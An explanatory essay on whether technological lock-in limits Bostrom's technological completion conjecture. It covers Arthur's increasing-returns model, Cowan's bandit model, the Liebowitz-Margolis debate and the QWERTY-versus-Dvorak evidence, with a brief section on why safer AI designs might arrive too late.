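# Path dependence and design lock-in as a limit on technological completion

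## What does the technological completion conjecture claim, and how could lock-in limit it?

The technological completion conjecture is the hypothesis that if people keep doing research, they will eventually gain every important capability that technology could give them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it and gave it its standard wording in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). Writers on large-scale risk have used it since, mostly to argue that dangerous inventions will eventually appear whatever any one country or laboratory decides.

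Economic historians use the term lock-in for cases where an industry settles on one way of doing a job and stays with it for generations, while other workable ways go undeveloped. This pattern seems to conflict with Bostrom's conjecture, but most abandoned engines, reactors and computers are not counterexamples to it. The conjecture is about which capabilities will be obtained, and a different design can often provide the same capability.

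### The wording

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...". He presents this as a bolder version of the expectation that most such capabilities will arrive in the long run. He also grants that a reader may like the general idea but doubt that it is strictly true, and so look for exceptions. Lock-in is a natural candidate for such an exception.

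Bostrom's conjecture is about capabilities rather than designs. A capability is something a technology lets people do, such as switching an electric current on and off, and a design is one particular way of providing it. Relays, vacuum tubes and transistors are all designs for an electrical switch. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg uses them to illustrate how technologies can substitute for each other, since a computer needs switches but in principle any kind will do. The conjecture could therefore be true even in a world that went straight to transistors and never made a vacuum tube.

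The words "important" and "basic" keep the claim from being absurd. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so, as Sandberg points out, there must be even fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He calls this an uninteresting complaint, and he is right if the two adjectives exclude such machines. But Bostrom gives no test for either word where he states the conjecture, and whether it seems true depends heavily on how broadly a capability is described. If the description is as narrow as "boiling water with uranium dissolved in molten salt", every unbuilt design becomes a missing capability and the conjecture looks false. Almost nothing could count against the conjecture if the description is as broad as "getting energy". A sensible rule is to describe the capability without mentioning the mechanism, and then ask whether anyone would have a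 serious reason to want it under that description. Electricity meets this standard, but electricity from one particular arrangement of pipes does not.

The word "obtained" is also ambiguous. Bostrom notes that having a capability does not mean that people will use it in any particular way, or at all. Sandberg sets a looser standard, under which it is enough that an advanced civilisation could achieve a missing capability if somebody needed or wanted it. Charles Babbage envisioned his mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991, but Sandberg adds that the workshops of Babbage's day could probably have met the tolerances. By this standard, Britain arguably had the capability all along, even though nobody who needed calculations done benefited from it.

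The condition that research continues is hard to fail. Bostrom argues that for humanity to level off by giving up technological development, every country and underground movement would have to give it up permanently. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) adds that he uses the word "technology" so broadly that a complete stop would mean something close to the end of inventive activity everywhere. A funding cut in one field would fall far short of that. Lock-in is therefore a more interesting threat to the conjecture than a collapse of civilisation. A collapse that ended all research for good would leave the conjecture untested, because the condition would fail. Under lock-in, research continues, often at a great pace, but most of it goes into one design, so the condition holds and only the conclusion is in doubt.

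Later paraphrases are less precise than Bostrom's 2009 wording, which is the one worth testing. Bostrom (2014), in the conference talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, put the conjecture in terms of "all possible general useful technologies", which sounds more like a claim about designs. *Technological completion conjecture*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, at first kept the 2009 wording and then dropped "important basic" in favour of all capabilities that the laws of physics allow. That claim is much stronger and much easier to refute with trivial examples.

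### When an unbuilt design matters

People have generated electricity from nuclear fission since the 1950s. Most power reactors today are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water both to carry off heat and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Engineers have worked out many other designs, but some, such as reactors whose fuel circulates in a hot liquid salt, have never gone beyond small experimental units.

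For electricity, reactor lock-in doesn't contradict Bostrom's conjecture, because the relevant capability is generating power from fission, and people already have it. That would still be true if none of the alternative reactor designs were ever built.

An unbuilt design matters more to the conjecture if it has a property that people would want for its own sake. Suppose one could shed its heat after any accident with no pumps, outside power or operators, for as long as necessary. "Nuclear power without the possibility of a meltdown" is a fair candidate for an important basic capability, because the description mentions no mechanism and plenty of people would want it. Even then, the unbuilt design counts against the conjecture only if no other design could provide the same safety. If engineers could provide it by modifying a light-water reactor, they would not need the unbuilt design to achieve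 the capability.

Lock-in matches one of the two ways in which Bostrom says his conjecture could be false. In this case, an important capability can be reached through only one possible technology, and people never develop that technology, although they could have and research continues. In the other case, a capability is physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort, and lock-in has no bearing on that. The first case requires that no other technology could provide the capability, a demanding condition that is easy to forget when the neglected design is attractive.

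Safety also comes in degrees, so the judgement is harder than the meltdown example suggests. A reactor with half the accident rate is better, but it is doubtful that it gives people a new capability. Somebody could reasonably say that lock-in to a less safe design had greatly harmed the world without depriving it of any capability that Bostrom predicted.

### What holds a design in place

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present costs and preferences. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis give the example of someone who parts their hair on the left on a whim and keeps doing so for life. Path dependence is extremely common and does not by itself imply a mistake.

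Lock-in is a narrower idea. Many industries try competing variants and then settle on one, the dominant design. The switching cost is whatever an adopter must spend or give up to move away from it, such as new equipment, retraining and lost compatibility with everyone else. A design is locked in when it stays dominant because each adopter would have to spend or give up more by leaving than by staying, whatever the design's merits. Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a standard example. Builders of new lines have nearly always adopted the gauge of the established lines they connect to, even when their engineers favoured another, according to *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net. Operators of existing lines are reluctant to convert unless their neighbours convert too.

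Bostrom allows that there may be important forks in technological development, where either path could be taken and the two could lead to quite different kinds of technological system. But he claims that the forks do not affect which basic capabilities people have in the end. Either people reach a neglected capability by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding makes the neglected direct route so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed". He compares research to pouring sand into a large but finite box. Where the sand is poured determines where heaps build up first, but the whole box fills if the pouring goes on long enough.

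The comparison of research to sand filling a box assumes that effort will spread to neglected technologies, which is the point at issue. Sand fills the corners because gravity pulls it down off the heaps. Where lock-in is strong, research effort tends to concentrate on the dominant design, because that design already has the customers, trained engineers and compatible equipment. Continued research alone is therefore not enough for Bostrom's second mechanism to work. Progress on the dominant design must also make its rivals easier to develop, and somebody must make the tiny effort then needed to develop them.

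Sandberg describes the conjecture as "in a sense a denial of the path dependency of technology". He means this about the very long run, and he adds that most discussion of path dependence has covered relatively short stretches of history. The conjecture has no deadline, so a keyboard layout that lasts a century and a half is only limited evidence against it. Bostrom asks people who think a difficult technology will never arrive whether they mean not in 50 years, not in 200, or not in 10,000.

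### Delayed, unbuilt for now, or lost for good

People who say that lock-in "killed" a technology may mean that it arrived late, that it is still missing and will probably stay missing for as long as the incumbent lasts, or that it is permanently gone.

A delay doesn't contradict the conjecture, which sets no dates, but it can be very harmful to people. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages, and thinks the opposite order would have prevented the massive pandemics that followed European contact with the Americas. This history is still consistent with the conjecture because vaccines were eventually developed.

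An alternative that stays unbuilt while the incumbent lasts is not a counterexample either, as long as incumbents are eventually replaced. The economic historian Paul David, whose work did much to draw attention to lock-in, thought they usually are. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) explains that the familiar story, in which an economy settles on one option and never changes, is an idealisation for teaching purposes. Keyboards and railway gauges have been stable for a long time, but real systems more often meet some disruption, which can come from inside the economy or from politics, culture or the physical environment. Each disruption gives the alternative another chance. Still, the replacement may come long after everyone who would have benefited has died, so for them it makes no practical difference whether the alternative is delayed or lost for good.

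Only the permanent loss of a design could contradict the conjecture, and only if that design was the sole route to an important basic capability. Forgetting a design does not make its loss permanent. Bostrom treats technology as useful information that people can pass on, and this information can vanish when its last holders die, but a later generation can work it out again because the laws of physics stay the same. Switching costs do not look sufficient either, since they deter people who already use the dominant design but do not stop a rival state, a university or a rich individual from building one working example. Sandberg notes that the desire for a capability may belong to an individual or a small group. The argument is weakest for designs that are useless or unaffordable below an enormous scale, because a small group cannot attempt them.

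A permanent gap would probably need something stronger than economics, such as a political order that blocked an alternative and never lost power. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, raises a possibility of this sort. New inventions have often upset existing power structures, and this source of disruption would disappear at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which all major technologies exist. Lock-in at that point would not threaten the conjecture, because people would already have the capabilities. The threat would come from an order that became immovable earlier, while some capabilities were still missing, but let research continue elsewhere. This is conceivable, but very different from the ordinary lock-in of keyboards and railways.

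### Why the timing matters for AI

Deep learning, the dominant design in artificial intelligence, is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights until its outputs fit the data. No engineer writes down the rules the network follows, and they are hard to work out from the weights. This makes it difficult to achieve interpretability and formal verification, two properties that people want in AI systems. Interpretability is the degree to which people can follow how a system reaches its outputs, and formal verification is a computer-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a stated specification.

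The ability to establish, before switching on a powerful AI system, that it will stay within set limits is a capability in Bostrom's sense. It is clearly important, and it can be described without specifying a mechanism. It is similar to the meltdown-proof reactor, but here nobody yet knows whether a rival to deep learning could provide the capability at the same level of performance, or whether deep learning itself could provide it.

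Even if the conjecture is true and such systems will exist one day, they may not exist when people need them. Sandberg thinks that disaster is likely if powerful AI arrives before a method of ensuring its safety. Bostrom argues more generally that even if every possible technology were bound to arrive, the order could make an important difference, and that protective technologies would ideally come before destructive ones.

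Sandberg observes that safety technologies often become ineffective when engineers add them late, and cites the security engineering maxim that security should be built in, not bolted on. His example is the permissive action link, a device to prevent the misuse of American nuclear weapons. Military resentment delayed its introduction for years after it became mandatory, and the codes may have been deliberately set to all zeros.

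Lock-in makes the timing worse because putting money and talent into the dominant kind of AI hastens the need for a safer kind and leaves fewer resources to develop it.

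## How can a design win without being the best?

Lock-in explains why an industry keeps a design it has settled on, but not how an inferior design could win when every buyer is free to pick a better one.

The best-known answer comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. His paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) studies markets with increasing returns to adoption, in which a design becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Arthur showed that in such markets chance can decide which design wins, and sensible choices by well-informed individuals can add up to a poor result for the group. He recalls in *Increasing Returns* that four leading journals turned the paper down over six years before the *Economic Journal* published a version in 1989.

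### Arthur's model

Two designs, A and B, do the same job. A long line of people will each need one of them, but nobody chooses until their old machine wears out. They must then choose at once, and they keep what they choose. Everyone knows exactly what each design would pay them at that moment. Half of them, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, naturally prefer B. For both types, a design's payoff also rises with the number of people who have already chosen it:

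| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S-type | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of earlier adopters, and r and s are the amounts each earlier adopter adds. The other terms are the payoffs before anyone adopts, with aR larger than bR and bS larger than aS.

An S-type abandons B when A gives the higher return, which happens when aS + s·nA > bS + s·nB. Rearranging gives nA − nB > (bS − aS)/s. The left side is A's lead, and the right side is the S-type's natural preference for B, measured in adopters. By the same steps, an R-type abandons A when B's lead, nB − nA, exceeds (aR − bR)/r.

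Until one design reaches the lead it needs, each buyer follows their own taste. A's lead rises by one when an R-type arrives and falls by one when an S-type arrives. Since nobody knows the order in which the old machines will wear out, the lead behaves like the winnings of a gambler who bets one coin on each toss. Arthur's "small events" are facts that an observer of the market does not know, and the only such fact in this model is the order of arrival. Once A's lead is big enough that S-types choose A too, it can only grow.

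Suppose each earlier adopter of a design adds 1 to its payoff. R-types initially get 17.5 from A and 10 from B, while S-types get 10 from A and 13.5 from B. S-types then switch to A once A leads by 4, and R-types switch to B once B leads by 8. Because each new adopter is equally likely to be either type, A's average lead at the end of the contest must be zero. If A wins with probability p, then 4p − 8(1 − p) = 0, so p = 8/(4 + 8) = 2/3. (The formula printed in Arthur's 1983 paper gives B's probability of winning as A's.) The square of the lead grows by one per adoption on average, so the expected number of adoptions before lock-in equals the average squared lead at the end, which is (2/3)×4² + (1/3)×8² = 32.

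A wins more often because its supporters are harder to convert. It is also better for this population as a whole, with an average starting payoff of 13.75 if everybody uses it, compared with 11.75 for B. B still takes the entire market one time in three, without any individual making a mistake.

In this model, luck mainly decides contests between designs with similar numbers of natural supporters, and a clear favourite rarely loses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical appendix, gives the formula for unequal numbers of the two types. In the example, A's chance of winning rises from 67% to 97% if 60% of arrivals are R-types, and falls to 19% if only 40% are.

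The result also becomes harder to reverse over time. When B first leads by 8, an R-type gains only half a unit by choosing it, so a subsidy for A slightly larger than that would bring the R-types back. A hundred adopters later, the subsidy would have to exceed 100 units. Arthur therefore concludes that small taxes and subsidies cannot move a locked-in market.

### A better design that starts slowly

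In another case from Arthur's 1989 article, all adopters are identical and chance plays no part. B starts at a lower level than A but improves faster. The economic historian Douglas Puffert reproduces the figures.

| Earlier adopters of the design | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
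| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 31 |

The first adopter compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. That makes A more attractive to the next person and leaves B's appeal unchanged, so everybody chooses A. After ninety adoptions A returns 19, whereas B would have returned 31 if the same ninety people had chosen it.

If each figure applies to ten adopters, a hundred people receive 1,450 in total from A and would have received 1,750 from B. But the first thirty would each have done worse with B, and B's total would not have caught up with A's until the seventieth adopter. To reach the better outcome, somebody therefore has to accept or cover an early loss for the benefit of later adopters.

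### When history washes out

These results depend on payoffs that rise with adoption. If r and s are zero, R-types always choose A and S-types always choose B. One design can still lead by chance, typically by about the square root of the number of adoptions, but the lead shrinks toward zero as a share of the market. After 100 adoptions A's share typically differs from 50% by about five percentage points, and after 10,000 by about half a point.

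Under diminishing returns, each adoption of a design lowers its payoff. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power. Builders use the best dam sites first, so each further dam costs more per unit of power. If A gets too far ahead, even R-types choose B, which brings the lead back towards zero. The market again ends up evenly split, and early accidents have no lasting effect.

Rival designs can also coexist because they suit different users. Arthur notes that two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market until the 1920s. The ring frame was more efficient but needed a narrow range of cotton grades, while the mule could spin a wider range, and manufacturers had access to different cotton.

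### Where increasing returns come from

Learning is the most general reason a design can win without being the best. Users discover faults, makers correct them, and the next version works better. Arthur's example is supersonic aircraft, which improved once designers had experience of them in the air. Even a producer with no competitors can be reluctant to give this knowledge up. *The Bayesian Foundations of Learning by Doing* (1994) models one such producer, who gains expertise by using a technology repeatedly and loses part of it by switching to another.

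Scale can help a design win by lowering its costs. If rail and road freight both become cheaper per ton as traffic grows, a new industrial region or a well-timed lobbying effort can give one of them an advantage that then increases, because lower costs attract more traffic and more traffic lowers costs further. Arthur suggests that this could leave different countries with different dominant forms of transport, even if they began with similar costs.

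The economist Oz Shy (2010) says network effects occur when people benefit directly from the number of others who use the same or a compatible technology. For example, driving on the left is useful only where other people do it too. Expectations matter as well as past adoptions, and Arthur thinks a belief about which standard will prevail can be self-fulfilling, even if it has little basis.

Complementary goods made by other companies have a similar effect. A video recorder is worth more if shops rent films in its format, and shops prefer to stock the format that most households can play.

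These sources of increasing returns do not have to last. Arthur points out that learning can run out and payoffs can level off. The market can then gradually come to resemble one with constant returns, and both designs may survive instead of one gaining a monopoly.

### How a dominant design forms

Arthur's contest begins with designs that are ready to adopt. In the 1970s the management scholars William Abernathy and James Utterback described an earlier stage, when neither makers nor customers know which features matter most. Makers therefore try many versions, using general-purpose tools that are easy to adapt. Eventually one combination of features attracts so many buyers that other firms copy it, and it becomes the dominant design.

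Competition then moves from the product to how firms make it. They buy specialised machinery, and costs fall. A radical change to the product would make that machinery useless, so most later innovations are small. One of Abernathy and Utterback's examples was the Douglas DC-3, a 1930s airliner that combined features from earlier aircraft. Airliners then changed mainly by refinement until jets arrived in the 1950s.

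Merit matters more in this account than in Arthur's, because the industry experiments before it settles on a design and the winner borrows from its rivals. But the winner suits the needs of the time when it won. Arthur thought that lock-in most often occurred in practice when people adopted a design for sound reasons and could not easily leave it when conditions changed. He cites as examples FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s, and the American colour television system.

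### Dropping a good design after bad luck

In Arthur's model, adopters know how much they will gain from each design, but with a new technology usually nobody knows this. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan draws on a problem in probability theory called the multi-armed bandit. A gambler faces a slot machine with several arms that pay out at different, unknown rates, and wants to play them in the order that wins the most. Each pull may win a prize and also gives the gambler some information about the arm. In Cowan's version, the arms are rival designs, and using a design also improves it.

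An invented case shows how a good design can lose. An established design succeeds in 50% of its trials. A new one succeeds in either 90% or 10%, and a central planner considers the two rates equally likely. The planner tries the new design once and it fails. By Bayes' rule, the chance that its success rate is 90% drops from 50% to 10%, and its expected success rate drops to 18%, below the established design's 50%.

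If the planner values a success 10% less for each trial of delay, the best policy is now to return to the established design permanently. Further trials could reveal that the new design is excellent, but the expected loss of successes in the meantime is too great. Even if the new design would succeed in 90% of trials, a planner following this policy abandons it about one time in nine, usually because its first trial failed. The planner never discovers the mistake, because an unused design produces no further results.

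When trials are costly and future benefits count for less than present ones, even the best possible plan will sometimes discard the better design. Increasing returns make this problem worse, since the established design keeps improving while the rejected one does not. A planner can reduce this kind of error because separate buyers have less reason to experiment. Each buyer bears the full cost of a failed trial, while everyone else shares the knowledge.

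### Can anyone profit by ending a mistake?

The strongest critics of lock-in accept that early events can have lasting effects, but doubt that markets stay with bad designs when people could do better. Liebowitz and Margolis divide path dependence into three degrees, which they illustrate with VHS and Beta, rival videotape formats of the 1970s and 1980s:

- First-degree path dependence does no harm. If the formats were equally good, the market's choice of VHS was arbitrary but cost nobody anything.
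- Second-degree path dependence leads to an outcome that people regret but could not have foreseen. This would be the case if Beta had turned out to be better only after VHS had won.
- Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error. People knew, or could have found out, that Beta was better, and could have adopted it for less than it was worth to them, but did not.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only avoidable path dependence conflicts with standard economics, and that it is rare because anyone who can end it stands to profit. Arthur's figures for identical adopters illustrate this. Suppose one company owns B and nobody owns A. The company can pay the first ten adopters slightly more than 6 each to choose B, and the next ten slightly more than 3 each, which costs about 90 in total. From the thirty-first adopter on, B is worth more to each adopter than an unused A, so the company can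 start charging for it. By the hundredth adopter, it could have collected up to about 840.

An owner of A could respond with its own subsidies, but Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of the more valuable design to be able to spend more. They put the spending limits at 1,450 for A and 2,090 for B. The table's figures for a hundred adopters add up to 1,750 for B, so B still has an advantage, but a smaller one than they calculate.

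The history of videotape supports them. Sony launched Beta in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS arrived there in 1977 with a larger cassette and a four-hour recording time, twice Beta's at the time, and was outselling Beta within months. Consumer tests found no consistent difference in picture quality. The owners of both formats spent heavily on promotion, and the format consumers preferred overcame the other's head start. But Sony built its lead when few households had a recorder, so VHS overtook Beta before lock-in had become strong.

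Delay makes a takeover much harder to profit from. Suppose A already has a hundred adopters and, if the table's trend continues, is worth 20 to the next one. The owner of B would now have to spend about 510 to win over the next sixty people, and could recover only about 260 from the forty after them. The takeover is profitable only if the owner can wait for many more customers. The owner must also know B's future payoffs, which are hard to predict when nobody has used the design.

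### The replies

Arthur deliberately limited his model to technologies that are open to all, and he says that patented techniques do not fit it. Liebowitz and Margolis had also argued that if payoffs depend on the final number of users, well-informed people will foresee B's success and choose it from the start. Arthur told them in correspondence that he meant payoffs to depend only on the number of earlier adopters. Even on their reading, universal adoption of B is only one of two stable outcomes, because if everyone expects everyone else to choose A, A is the sensible choice. Arthur later wrote that a company can get ahead "by chance or clever strategy", so a sponsor's campaign is another event that can tip the market in either direction.

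In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David (2000) objects to the three degrees themselves. He insists that path dependence describes how a process unfolds, and that the efficiency of its outcome is a separate question. He also argues that avoidable errors are rare because of how they are defined. If everyone would gain from a change even after all the costs of organising it, rational people would already have made it.

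David's most practical objection concerns switching costs. If switching to a better design would cost more than it is worth today, Liebowitz and Margolis would say that staying is now efficient. David replies that society might have avoided the switching cost by choosing differently at the start, and that economists should count this loss when they advise on new technologies. He mentions the software that programmers had to repair before the year 2000. The repairs were worth making, but they were partly a deferred cost of earlier decisions.

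Puffert adds that the two sides are often discussing different things. Defenders of path dependence usually cite cases of poor foresight, where nobody had the knowledge needed for a profitable rescue. He thinks this is compatible with much of what Liebowitz and Margolis say about forward-looking behaviour. The dispute over the typewriter keyboard has not settled the matter, because it is largely about the facts of that one case.

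The technological completion conjecture does not depend on who is right about market failure. A design can remain undeveloped because nobody knows how good it would become. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this happens and deny only that it counts as inefficiency. They also point out that the claim that a neglected design would have overtaken the winner with the same investment can be neither proved nor refuted. Arthur's model shows that a discarded design may have been better, but it gives no reason to think that any particular one was.

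### A fixed list of designs

Arthur's adopters choose between two designs, A and B, which are both available from the beginning. No third design ever arrives, and nobody chooses twice. Cowan's gambler also has a fixed set of arms. These assumptions make the models easier to solve, but they matter a great deal for a conjecture about the very long run.

If adopters are identical, a new design C with a payoff of 21 for its first user would win every later customer from a design A with a payoff of 20, no matter how A had come to dominate. C would need to beat the same payoff at any date if A's levelled off at 20, but if A's kept rising at the same rate, it would reach 110 after a thousand adoptions, and C would have to be far better to win customers. Levelling off seems more realistic when the payoff grows through learning. *The Bayesian Foundations of Learning by Doing* assumes that experience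 with any one technology has limited benefits, so the producer it models can keep growing in the long run only by repeatedly moving to better technologies. Converters that let a new design work with existing equipment can also make it easier for that design to win customers.

Microwave transmission is David's example of an outside innovation that ended a lock-in. It became available in the 1950s, undermined the regulations that had shaped the American telephone industry, and eventually led to the break-up of AT&T.

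Yet C and several later designs can each become dominant without anyone going back to B, the design that lost the first contest.

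## Is the QWERTY keyboard an inferior design that cannot be dislodged?

August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented the Dvorak keyboard in the 1930s as a replacement for QWERTY, which remains the standard layout and is named after the first six letters of its top row. They put the most common letters in the middle row, where the fingers rest. Computers now include the Dvorak layout free of charge, so anyone can switch to it, but very few people use it.

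Economists who believe in lock-in made QWERTY their main example, and their opponents have disputed it for decades. The best evidence suggests that the Dvorak layout is at most a few percent faster, which is too little to make learning it worthwhile for most people.

### How QWERTY won, in David's account

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, begins with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. Each key on his machine swung a metal typebar up against the underside of the paper. Typebars struck in quick succession could clash and jam. The typist couldn't see the printing, and could type on without noticing that a stuck bar was printing the same letter over and over. Sholes spent six years improving the machine and rearranged its alphabetical keyboard by trial and error to reduce the clashes. The arms maker Remington took over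 production in 1873, and its mechanics more or less finished the layout.

QWERTY's early lead was tiny. The machine cost $125, the business was close to bankruptcy in 1878, and David estimates that the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival makers soon sold typewriters that had no typebars to jam. Some of these had the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held the letters DHIATENSOR, enough to spell more than 70% of English words.

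David thinks touch typing decided the contest. It appeared in the late 1880s, and from the start its teachers adapted it to Remington's layout. The first of his three conditions for lock-in, technical interrelatedness, held because a typewriter was of little use without a typist who knew its keyboard. The second, economies of scale, held because each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave typists more reason to learn QWERTY, which in turn gave other offices more reason to buy one. The third, quasi-irreversibility of investment, held because typists could not easily unlearn their skill.

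Manufacturers, by contrast, could change their keys cheaply. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option, just as engineers were removing the mechanical reason for the layout. David concluded that competition had pushed the industry to standardise too early "on the wrong system".

James Densmore, Sholes's financial backer, noticed the switching cost before the machine went on sale. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) quotes a letter of November 1872 in which he complains that after a change of layout he "had to unlearn as well as learn". He thought the arrangement made little or no difference, but that it was better to have all the machines alike.

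### What the Dvorak experiments measured

David calls QWERTY "the wrong system", which implies that a better one exists, and he offers Dvorak's. He cites wartime US Navy experiments in which the efficiency gain supposedly repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

Dvorak, then a lieutenant commander, ran the Navy's 1944 study and wrote the report himself, according to Galbraith and Kay. He also stood to earn licence fees if offices adopted his layout. The report claimed that QWERTY typists who retrained on Dvorak improved "eleven times as rapidly" as typists did on the standard keyboard. The rate of improvement is a poor guide to final speed, because people who start again on an unfamiliar layout have much more room to improve. According to a popular account in the Watchtower Online Library, the 14 retrained typists did 74% more work with 68% better accuracy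 within a month. The Navy ordered several thousand Dvorak typewriters, but the Treasury Department blocked the order.

In the 1950s the federal government considered Dvorak for its typists, and the General Services Administration commissioned Earle Strong to test it. According to the encyclopedia article *Dvorak keyboard layout*, Strong retrained a group of QWERTY typists on Dvorak until they regained their old speed, which took 100 hours. He then brought in QWERTY typists of equal ability and gave them more QWERTY training while the Dvorak group continued with theirs. This controlled for practice, since almost anyone types faster with more of it.

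The Dvorak group typed no faster and less accurately, and Strong's 1956 report advised against the change. His test had only 20 typists, which is enough to cast serious doubt on gains as large as the Navy's, but he could easily have missed a difference of a few percent.

Later ergonomic studies did find differences of that size. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (Kay, 2011) lists three estimates of Dvorak's advantage in average speed: 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. Galbraith and Kay doubt that the advantage is even this large, because QWERTY often alternates between the hands, which speeds up typing. But they checked only the ten most common letter pairs and the five most common triples.

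These figures give a rough idea of whether retraining saves time. A typist who loses 100 hours to training and then works 5% faster needs 2,000 hours of typing to recover the time. That is about 16 months for someone who types six hours every working day, and five and a half years for someone who types an hour a day. With a gain of 2.3%, the typist needs about 4,300 hours. To recover 100 hours within ten eight-hour days, as in David's Navy example, typists would have to become 125% faster. The calculation favors Dvorak because it assumes typists are faster after 100 hours of training, when Strong's typists had only regained their old speed.

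Beginners have no old typing speed to lose by learning Dvorak. Time magazine once reported that, according to teachers at the University of Chicago's elementary school, children learned to type twice as fast on Dvorak. The teachers' announcement is weaker evidence than Strong's matched groups. Most typewriter manufacturers offered the layout by then, but they had sold only 1,000 machines with it.

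### The attack on David's story

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, argued that the case for Dvorak rested on dubious experiments, and that better experiments showed retraining could never be profitable. Popular accounts credited QWERTY's success to its victory in a single typing contest, but they found that typists on rival keyboards had won other well-known contests. Liebowitz and Margolis inferred from the fierce competition among manufacturers over features that QWERTY must have spread because it worked well.

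Puffert points out that this hardly affects David's explanation of the 1890s. In David's account, the contest mattered because it showed that touch typing worked when teachers taught it only on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that makers of rival machines could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that any did so when it mattered. Their criticism is therefore much stronger against David's claim that the industry chose badly than against his account of how it chose.

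Kay objected in 2011 that even a 2.3% advantage should help a product win in a competitive market, unless something prevents it. The cost of retraining is enough to explain why the advantage didn't win over trained typists. His objection is stronger for beginners.

David replied that path dependence need not mean inefficiency. This protects the theory but gives up much of what made his 1985 paper famous, because calling a system "wrong" is a claim about efficiency. He also suggested that economists who resisted his historical approach were themselves locked in by the effort they had already put into another way of thinking.

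### Would QWERTY win again?

Kay later studied Sholes's typewriter itself. Its 44 typebars hung in a circle, and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam. Only 18 of the bars carried numbers or punctuation, so some of the 26 letters had to be neighbours. Kay counted how often a typist copying Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of 145,000 words, would strike two letters on neighbouring bars in succession. Galbraith and Kay add the same count for the Dvorak layout.

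| Layout on Sholes's machine | Neighbouring letters struck in succession | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 146 | once in 1,000 words |
| Dvorak | 2,358 | once in 61 words |
| Alphabetical | 5,599 | once in 26 words |

QWERTY was an excellent layout for Sholes's typewriter, and Dvorak would have been a bad one. Kay's 2013 paper is titled *Rerun the tape of history and QWERTY always wins*, and Galbraith and Kay argue that the layout was deliberately engineered and that its survival does not depend on its history. They also reject the story that Sholes wanted to slow typists down, which Arthur repeats in an article from the research institute IIASA. Sholes's letters repeatedly express hope for higher speeds.

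Nobody has found a document in which the inventors explain the layout. Hackaday's *The Origin of QWERTY* (2016) denies that jamming influenced it and emphasises that the first users were mainly Morse operators. Galbraith and Kay went through about 600 of the inventors' papers and found only a few minor references to keyboard design, a scarcity they attribute to trade secrecy. Densmore's remark that the arrangement made little difference suggests a simpler reason, that the inventors did not think the layout worth writing about.

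In 2011 Kay took his count as strong support for David and Arthur's view that history mattered, because it showed a layout that solved a temporary problem and stayed in use after the problem was gone. Galbraith and Kay also found that swapping some letters, such as V and J, would have prevented jams about equally well. If history began again with Sholes's machine, something like QWERTY would probably emerge, though perhaps with a different name, but if it began with a typewriter that had no typebars, nobody would need to separate letters to prevent jams.

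### When only retraining is left

As Anson, Simpson and colleagues note, every major operating system now includes Dvorak, and users can turn it on in seconds. Colemak, a layout from 2006, is also free. PC Gamer's *Colemak is a revelatory keyboard layout but there's no killing QWERTY* reports that about 100,000 people have switched to it, making it the third most popular layout for typing in English.

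Galbraith and Kay regard QWERTY's continued dominance as perhaps the most compelling evidence against path dependence. That dominance does show that equipment prices did not keep QWERTY in place, but David never claimed they did. He argued that in the 1890s keyboards were already becoming cheaper to change, while typists' habits were becoming more expensive to change.

Free software has removed most of the need for coordination, however. A typist in 1900 had to know the layout offices used, whereas someone with their own laptop can switch without asking anybody. Most adults who stay with QWERTY today are probably making a sensible choice, since they would gain little by switching. Children could learn Dvorak as easily as QWERTY, but printed keys and shared computers still favour QWERTY.

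Official backing does not guarantee that another layout will displace QWERTY. Turkey made the F keyboard, a layout designed for Turkish, its national standard in 1955, decades before personal computers, and the government later tried to require it in the public sector. But *Analyzing Turkish F and Turkish E keyboard layouts using learning curves* (2019) reports that a version of QWERTY with added Turkish letters is the most common keyboard in the country.

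### Phones and headsets

QWERTY habits should matter less on devices where people type in a new way. In *SlideRing*, Sun, Jia and Jiao (2026) tested a virtual reality system in which users enter letters by tapping or sliding their thumbs along their fingers. Twelve students practised for half an hour a day with two layouts, one that imitated QWERTY and an optimised one that gave common letters the easiest gestures. On the first day they averaged 10.55 words per minute with the QWERTY-like layout and 7.43 with the optimised one. By the fifth day the optimised layout was slightly ahead, at 15.75 against 15.25, and the students found it less physically tiring.

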